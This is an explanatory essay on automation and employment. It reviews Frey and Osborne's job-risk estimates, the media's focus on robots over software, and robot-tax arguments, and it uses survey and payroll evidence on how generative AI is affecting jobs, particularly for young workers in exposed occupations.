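The BBC nevertheless called its online version of Frey and Osborne's estimates "Will a robot take your job?" It had 1.3 million views on its first day in 2015 and 2 million within a week, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*. Frey and Osborne helped the BBC build the tool, so journalists were not solely responsible for the wording. Axios' *Expert doubles down* has the headline "robots still threaten 47% of U.S. jobs", but its opening says that automation threatens them. By 2019 such headlines were common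 enough for Coelli and Borland to write a rebuttal for general readers, The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs*.

Academics have also treated research on computers as research on robots. *You have been terminated*, a paper on taxing robots, lists Frey and Osborne's estimate under research on robots and the labour market. It also describes a study by Autor and colleagues, apparently their 2003 article on computers and routine tasks, as one of the earliest investigations of how robots affect employment.

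Opinion surveys often ask about robots and computers together. According to *Debating the Future of Work*, 65% of the American workers Pew questioned in 2015 expected robots and computers to replace a large proportion of human labour. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* appears to describe the same result as "robots, not humans", dropping computers. Software companies have encouraged people to group software with robots by selling programs that copy a clerk's keystrokes under the name "robotic process automation".

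However, if "robot" could mean anything from a welding arm to a billing program, the debate may have been broader than its headlines suggested. A payroll clerk who looked up the job on the BBC's page was reading mainly about software, despite the page's title. The loose use of the word therefore partly explains the focus on robots, but it also gives some reason to doubt that the focus was so strong.

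### How the 47% has held up

Broady and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, checked the forecast against employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. They matched 70 occupations with Frey and Osborne's probabilities:

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
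| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did better on average, as the forecast suggested. The difference between the high- and moderate-risk groups is not very informative, because the averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size. The number of fashion and other models, whose jobs Frey and Osborne had given a 0.98 probability of automation, rose by 131%. Without them, employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6% on average, the same as in the moderate-risk group. The pay figures overstate the growth in real pay, since consumer prices rose by roughly 23% over the same years.

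Some of the steepest falls in employment were in jobs that software can do. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%, switchboard operators by 47% and proofreaders by 33%. But the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42%, although computers probably replaced few of them, and the number of people operating computer-controlled machine tools rose by 17%.

This is a weak test of the forecast. Broady and colleagues took their 70 occupations from lists of the jobs most and least open to help from AI chatbots, so the sample does not represent the whole labour market. The period includes the pandemic, and they do not claim that automation caused any of the changes.

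Coelli and Borland studied a wider set of occupations from 2013 to 2018. They found that once they accounted for the older division between routine and non-routine work, the probabilities did not help predict which occupations would shrink. They also doubted the original labels. For example, the experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job involves interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results.

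Other critics looked at total job numbers. Social Europe's *Robots, jobs and the future of work* (2021) reports an OECD finding that employment grew between 2012 and 2019 even in the occupations and countries the OECD had considered most at risk, though more slowly than elsewhere. ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, said in *Oops* (2022) that the predicted losses had not happened. That was early to judge a forecast of 10 to 20 years, and ITIF treated an estimate of what machines could do as a count of jobs that would disappear.

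### Visible machines and quiet losses

A robot may also attract attention because people can see it doing what a worker used to do. A photograph of a robot arm on a car assembly line shows this immediately, but a photograph of a clerk using new invoicing software looks much like one of a clerk using the old software. Brookings' *'Job stealing' robots are an economic distraction* argues that reporters can easily name the occupations that automation threatens, while the benefits of automation are spread thinly across the economy and are hard to describe.

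The most shared story about workplace automation in 2019 may support this. It was about shoppers who refused to use self-checkout machines because the machines would "kill jobs", and it drew 435,000 reactions, shares and comments. It was its publisher's only article on the subject, yet the publisher ranked first in NewsWhip's *How will automation and technology shape the future of the workforce?* A self-checkout machine isn't a robot, but it physically takes a cashier's place.

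Very few people ever see an industrial robot at work. Three-quarters of Europe's manufacturing robots are in the car, rubber and plastics, and metal products industries. In 2017 the German vehicle industry had 27% of Europe's robots but less than 1% of its jobs. By contrast, most people have watched a computer take over part of their own work. If they think of robots first when they think of automation, the image probably comes from films and news pictures rather than experience.

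Job losses from software can also be easy to miss because they often happen through slower hiring. Cabot Bank, for instance, could shrink one department without layoffs because so many clerks left each year anyway. That leaves reporters with no laid-off workers to interview. No study seems to have tested whether this affected news coverage, and slower hiring doesn't distinguish software from robots very well. Dauth and colleagues found that German workers in factories exposed to robots mostly kept their jobs, while young people found fewer openings in manufacturing. Some losses from software are also easy to see. Brookings cites travel agents as an occupation that has all but disappeared because of automation and the internet.

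Geography may matter more. Robots did the most damage in places such as Detroit, where a closed production line affects the whole town and can affect an election. Payroll software that removes a few jobs in every city has no comparable effect on a swing state. Axios' *China blamed for destroying U.S. manufacturing* (2018) describes a draft paper in which Frey linked robots to the 2016 presidential vote. Support for Donald Trump was greater in areas where firms had adopted relatively many robots, even after the researchers allowed for competition from Chinese imports. Frey concluded that slower adoption would have given Hillary Clinton Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

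Job losses concentrated in one town explain why people there are angry, but not why anyone would blame robots. Many voters in such places were hearing much more about China.

Finally, robots are easier for economists to count. The International Federation of Robotics publishes robot counts by industry, country and year, so researchers could estimate the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, and journalists had a figure to report. No equivalent count exists for software. A working-paper version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* was among the ten most-linked items in Ndulue's collection. Mishel and Bivens complain that reporters covered the paper's result for robots but ignored its finding that other information technology had a neutral or positive effect on jobs.

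The data can't have started the debate, though, because the BBC's page and the *Atlantic* cover story "A World Without Work" both date from 2015, two years before that paper appeared. Economists had also been publishing estimates of how computers affected wages since the early 1990s, so a reporter who wanted numbers on software could have found some.

### Whom people blame

Debate about automation is mostly about other people's jobs, and people react differently to that than to the prospect of losing their own. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine a firm replacing staff with either other people or machines. When the staff were strangers, 67% preferred human replacements, according to Workplace Insight (2019). When participants imagined losing their own job, only 40% did.

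The researchers' explanation is that losing a job to a more capable person hurts someone's self-esteem more than losing it to a machine, though people saw the machine as a greater threat to their future income. Participants felt more anger and sadness about strangers who lost their jobs to robots than to other people, which might help explain why stories about robots spread. But the study groups "machines, robots or software" together, so it can't show that robots provoke more anger than software. It also measured reactions to imagined events.

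In a 2019 press release from the Technical University of Munich, Fuchs suggested that workers' representatives might protest less about automation than about outsourcing. This was a guess for later research to test, but American evidence points in a similar direction. Mutz (2021) found in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* that trade was the main explanation for the loss of factory jobs in public discussion in 2018. Robots may therefore have dominated discussion of automation but not of factory closures.

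Mutz also ran two experiments that varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. The attribution affected their support for international trade, how strongly they felt about the losses, and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back. When white Americans attributed even a single lost job to trade, their sense of national superiority increased.

Correcting people's beliefs seems to be harder. *Automation, immigration and fear* (Axios, 2019) reports three studies in which Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, gave people evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs than trade or immigration. Their views on trade and immigration did not change. The two sets of results are compatible if the explanation people already accept affects their politics but new information rarely changes that explanation.

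Whether Americans were wrong to blame trade depends on whether it is compared with robots alone or with all automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced employment two to three times as much as robots did. Counting software and other machinery along with robots might reverse that ranking, but no one has measured their effect on total employment well enough to say.

### Taxing robots but not software

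The choice of word matters when someone proposes a tax. In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that a robot that takes someone's job should be taxed. The website Quartz put the idea in a headline, and its article was among the ten most-linked items in Ndulue's collection.

The argument for a robot tax is that a worker earning $50,000 a year pays income tax and a machine doing the same work does not. But an insurance company that replaces ten claims clerks with software causes the same loss of income tax as a car maker that replaces ten welders with robots, and a robot tax would fall only on the car maker. The tax would also need a legal definition of a robot. Under the Census Bureau's definition, a programmable arm would count but a computer-controlled cutting machine would not.

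A tax on software would cover more of the job displacement than a tax on robots, but it would be harder to target. The Bureau's survey found that robots are much more likely than software to be used to automate tasks. Much of the revenue from a software tax would therefore come from programs that help people work, such as an architect's drawing package.

### The argument that robots are a distraction

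Mishel and Bivens think the whole debate about automation, not only its emphasis on robots, distracts from the policies they blame for holding down pay, such as those on trade and unions.

They argue in part that the estimated job losses from robots are small. The 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs* put the national loss at 360,000 to 670,000 jobs over 17 years, or at most about 40,000 a year. The paper's preferred estimate was that robots reduced the share of people in work by 0.34 percentage points. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, that share fell by 4.1 points between 2000 and 2016, about twelve times as much. The *New York Times* nevertheless reported the paper as evidence that automation was a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade.

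They also argue that automation had slowed by the time the public began to worry about it. Growth in software investment had fallen from about 16% a year before 2002 to about 4% after 2007. Growth in computer hardware investment fell from 15.6% a year in 1995–2002 to 4.8% in 2007–2016. If firms had been replacing workers faster than ever, they should have been buying this equipment faster than ever.

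These figures are good evidence against a sudden surge of automation in the 2010s. They don't show that automation had stopped, because software investment nearly doubled between 2002 and 2016. Large losses could also have come earlier, since software investment grew fastest between 1973 and 2002, when firms were computerizing much of their clerical work. The headlines about robots came a decade or more later, so slow investment in the 2010s is little evidence of whether software had already changed who earned what.

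Mishel and Bivens do not test whether talk of robots pushed other subjects out of the news. Ndulue found that 17% of the American stories mentioned inequality and many discussed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. So the coverage led to arguments about policy, though Mishel and Bivens consider basic income a poor answer to the problem.

The World Economic Forum's *Are employers, not robots, to blame for job losses?* argues that the sentence "robots will steal our jobs" leaves out the employer who buys the robot and decides what happens to the staff. Blaming software leaves out the employer too. At Cabot Bank, managers using the same imaging system created narrow jobs on one floor and broader, better-paid jobs on another.

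Mishel and Bivens want a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and lower unemployment. They argue that these would also help workers displaced by machines more than retraining would, because a retrained worker still needs a decent job to go to. That recommendation doesn't depend on their claim that automation has had little to do with inequality, and it applies equally to a bookkeeper replaced by an accounting program and a welder replaced by a robot.

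## Whether the pattern holds for software that learns from data

Payroll programs and spreadsheets can do only what a programmer has spelled out. Machine learning produces software that works out its own rules from examples, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way. It lets computers do many tasks that were beyond them according to the routine-task model. Economists have only a few years of evidence on how this has affected jobs, and they disagree about how to interpret it.

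### From written rules to examples

Older programs ran into a limit that Autor calls "Polanyi's paradox." People follow some rules that they cannot state, so programmers cannot write those rules down. His examples of tasks that depend on such rules include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph.

If a programmer defines a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, a program that uses this definition to recognize chairs will reject stools. If the programmer drops the arms and the back, the program will accept tables. A schoolchild can tell chairs from other objects nearly every time but could not explain how. A machine-learning program can learn to recognize chairs without a definition. It starts from a large set of pictures that people have already labeled as chairs or other objects, adjusts its calculations until its answers match the labels,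 and can then classify new pictures.

In 2014, Autor found the results of software that learns from data uneven. IBM's Watson computer had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Some researchers suspected that such programs would always miss the most important exceptions. AI has since improved far more than this suspicion implied. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of American workers who prepare research reports do so with help from generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

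A routine task is still one with known rules, but computers are no longer limited to such tasks. Whether a task can be automated now depends more on whether software has plenty of examples to learn from and how serious a wrong guess would be.

### Checking an invoice

Both kinds of software can help a clerk who receives an invoice for $9,800 of office furniture. A program that follows written rules can look up the supplier on an approved list, multiply the quantity by the price and search for an earlier invoice with the same number. Each check has a right answer, and a 1990s accounting package could do all three.

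Whether the invoice looks fraudulent is harder to say. An experienced clerk may sense that something is wrong without being able to give a rule that catches frauds and lets honest invoices through. A learning program starts from past invoices that auditors have marked as honest or fraudulent, and estimates how much each feature should count. A very simple version, with invented numbers, might be:

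score = −5 + 2.5 × (new bank account) + 1.2 × (just under the approval limit) + 1.5 × (new supplier)

chance of fraud = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. An invoice with none of them has a 0.7% chance of being fraudulent. If the supplier has just changed its bank account, the chance is 8%. If the amount is also just below the level that requires a manager's approval, the chance is 21%, and with all three features it is 55%.

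The firm still has to choose how high the probability of fraud must be before it investigates. If it chooses 20%, some honest suppliers will wait for their money while someone calls them. The program will also repeat the auditors' mistakes, because it treats every fraud they missed as an honest invoice.

Anyone can see why this formula flagged an invoice. Large modern models contain billions of such numbers, and their programmers often cannot explain a particular result. Autor called it an irony of machine learning that the programs cannot "tell" people their rules either. An accounts department may therefore hesitate to refuse a payment based only on a model's output.

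### Which jobs AI seems likely to affect

Business software took over mainly middle-wage work. Webb applied the patent method he had used for software and robots to AI, and found in 2020 that AI patents were aimed at high-skilled tasks. Assuming that demand for the exposed occupations would fall as it had in the past, he projected that AI would lower the wages of well-paid workers relative to those of low-paid workers, reducing the 90/10 ratio, but would not affect the top 1%.

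Webb's patents came from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and newer measures explain more of the differences between occupations in how many workers use generative AI. Bick and colleagues found that his scores explain about 23% of these differences, while the best of the other scores they tested explain about half.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, tested the historical relationship itself over a much longer period. They had a language model describe the tasks of each occupation in the US census in every decade from 1850 to 2010, and measured how closely the descriptions matched new patents. A modern model may describe the work of 1850 inaccurately, and such errors are hard to detect.

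NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026) separates an occupation's average exposure from how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. Automatic telephone exchanges took over nearly everything an operator did, so operators lost their jobs. A program that fills in an economist's expense claims takes over one small task, which leaves more time for research. According to the paper, average exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over the next decade. For a given average, concentration one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 to 7 points more growth.

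Office occupations whose mental tasks were more exposed to new technology gained jobs before 1960 but lost jobs later.

To project the effects of AI, Liu and colleagues assumed that it can do mental tasks that take less than a year to learn, can partly do those that take one to five years, and cannot do the rest. They also assumed that its price will fall for a decade by 13% a year, the rate at which computer prices fell between 1984 and 2015. In their model, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated. Relative to middle-wage occupations, demand falls by 0.59% a year for managers and 0.85% a year for clerical and technical workers. The clerical decline adds up to about 8% over ten years, so clerks would again be among the workers who lose most.

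The five-year limit may be too cautious. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) that AI's score on a test of software engineering rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. When Liu and colleagues used a different measure of what AI can do, the predicted annual loss for sales and professional workers rose from 0.29% to 0.82%. Their model also leaves out any new tasks that AI creates for people.

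A smaller gap in wages would not necessarily mean a smaller gap in incomes, because the owners of AI also gain. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, found that AI raises wealth inequality most when firms can choose how much of it to adopt, since the savings from automating high-wage tasks lead them to adopt far more. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, in *Unslicing the pie*, found some early evidence of a shift in income towards owners in European regions since 2000. A doubling of AI innovation in a region went with a fall of 0.7% to 1.6% in labour's share of income. They estimate that AI has lowered that share by 0.20 to 0.46 percentage points, from an average of 52%.

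### Who uses AI at work

Exposure scores describe what AI could help with, so Bick and colleagues asked workers what they use it for. In four national surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed people the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job.

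Clerical workers used it much less than their exposure scores predicted, while some workers with more freedom in their jobs used it more:

| Occupation | Predicted share using generative AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
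| Network administrators | 57% | 82% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks may have fewer of the skills that make AI useful, and that employers restrict its use for work involving confidential records and standard procedures. The invoice clerk's work fits this explanation. Only 7.9% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance used generative AI to do so, compared with a predicted 27.6%.

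The survey covers only generative AI that workers know they are using, so it would miss a fraud-scoring program inside the accounts system or a program that had replaced the clerk altogether.

People doing the same task differ in whether they use AI. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in use. The task and the identity of the worker together explain 44%, mainly because some people use AI for much of their work and others for none of it. Bick and colleagues find signs that people who learn to use AI for one task start using it for others, so use within each job may keep growing.

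### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

They found no sign of economy-wide job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

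Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is now about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% figure compares two groups of young workers, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated. If young people who would have become customer service agents went into nursing instead, employment would fall in one group and rise in the other, and both changes would widen the gap.

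Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those in which they work on tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in delegation. It did not fall with collaborative use, which was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is responsible for the decline, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce such a pattern.

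The conversation records are a weak basis for it, however. Bick and colleagues point out that the software that sorts chats into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer's or a researcher's use of AI can therefore be counted under the wrong occupation.

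### Rival explanations

Other things also changed for young office workers after 2021. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, more people worked from home, and the pandemic had disrupted the education of many new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how much of the gap remained after they allowed for each. These figures compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, at firms in the data since 2018:

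| Factor taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for the share of graduates changes the estimate most, but that change is hard to interpret. If AI is best at what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. If employers have become less keen on recent graduates for other reasons, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

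Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and other researchers have found that they were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022 and that the relative decline continued for more than three years afterwards, whereas a simple return to normal would have stopped once the gain was gone.

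A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 in the government's American Community Survey, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than average, and some young people may have found exposed jobs at firms outside the sample.

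Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

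This contradicts the payroll findings less directly than it seems to, because graduates who cannot find jobs exposed to AI may take others, which keeps them out of the unemployment figures but may waste some of their training. Still, if AI had already removed many first jobs across the economy, unemployment would probably have risen somewhat.

### How this compares with earlier software

Workers have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted computers. In October 1989, ten years after VisiCalc went on sale, 37% of American workers used a computer at work. Generative AI use passed that level less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison favors AI because most people already owned a device that could run it, while employers in the 1980s had to buy the machines.

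Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations has also fallen quickly, by about 3% a year, compared with about 1% a year for accounting clerks between 1980 and 2018. But the clerks' figure covers workers of all ages. When a firm stops recruiting, it loses its youngest staff first, so total employment in an occupation changes much more slowly than employment among the young.

AI exposes more graduates than earlier software did, but bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are also highly exposed. Women are more exposed than men at every age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steeper average declines among young women than among young men.

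The age pattern is the reverse of the historical one. Liu and colleagues found that new technology had hurt older workers most, because it reduced the value of skills they had spent years acquiring. They expected young people, who can retrain more easily, to suffer less from AI too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is instead replacing knowledge learned from books, which is most of what beginners offer, while experienced workers also have knowledge that comes only from practice. Their evidence that AI replaces book knowledge disappears when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. Firms may also find it easier to cancel a vacancy than to dismiss someone, in which case older workers could be affected later.

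Slower hiring is the most familiar part of the pattern, as at Cabot Bank and in the German factories that bought robots.

Pay has not yet followed the earlier pattern. Acemoglu and Restrepo linked automation to large wage losses over 36 years, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in basic pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut wages quickly. Another possible explanation, based on Autor and Thompson's theory, is that AI may be removing expert tasks from some jobs and simple tasks from others, with opposite effects on pay.

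Wages could still fall in less exposed occupations if displaced workers crowd into them, as seems to have happened in manual service work when routine jobs disappeared. Young people have been moving towards less exposed occupations since 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found no sign that pay there is lagging.
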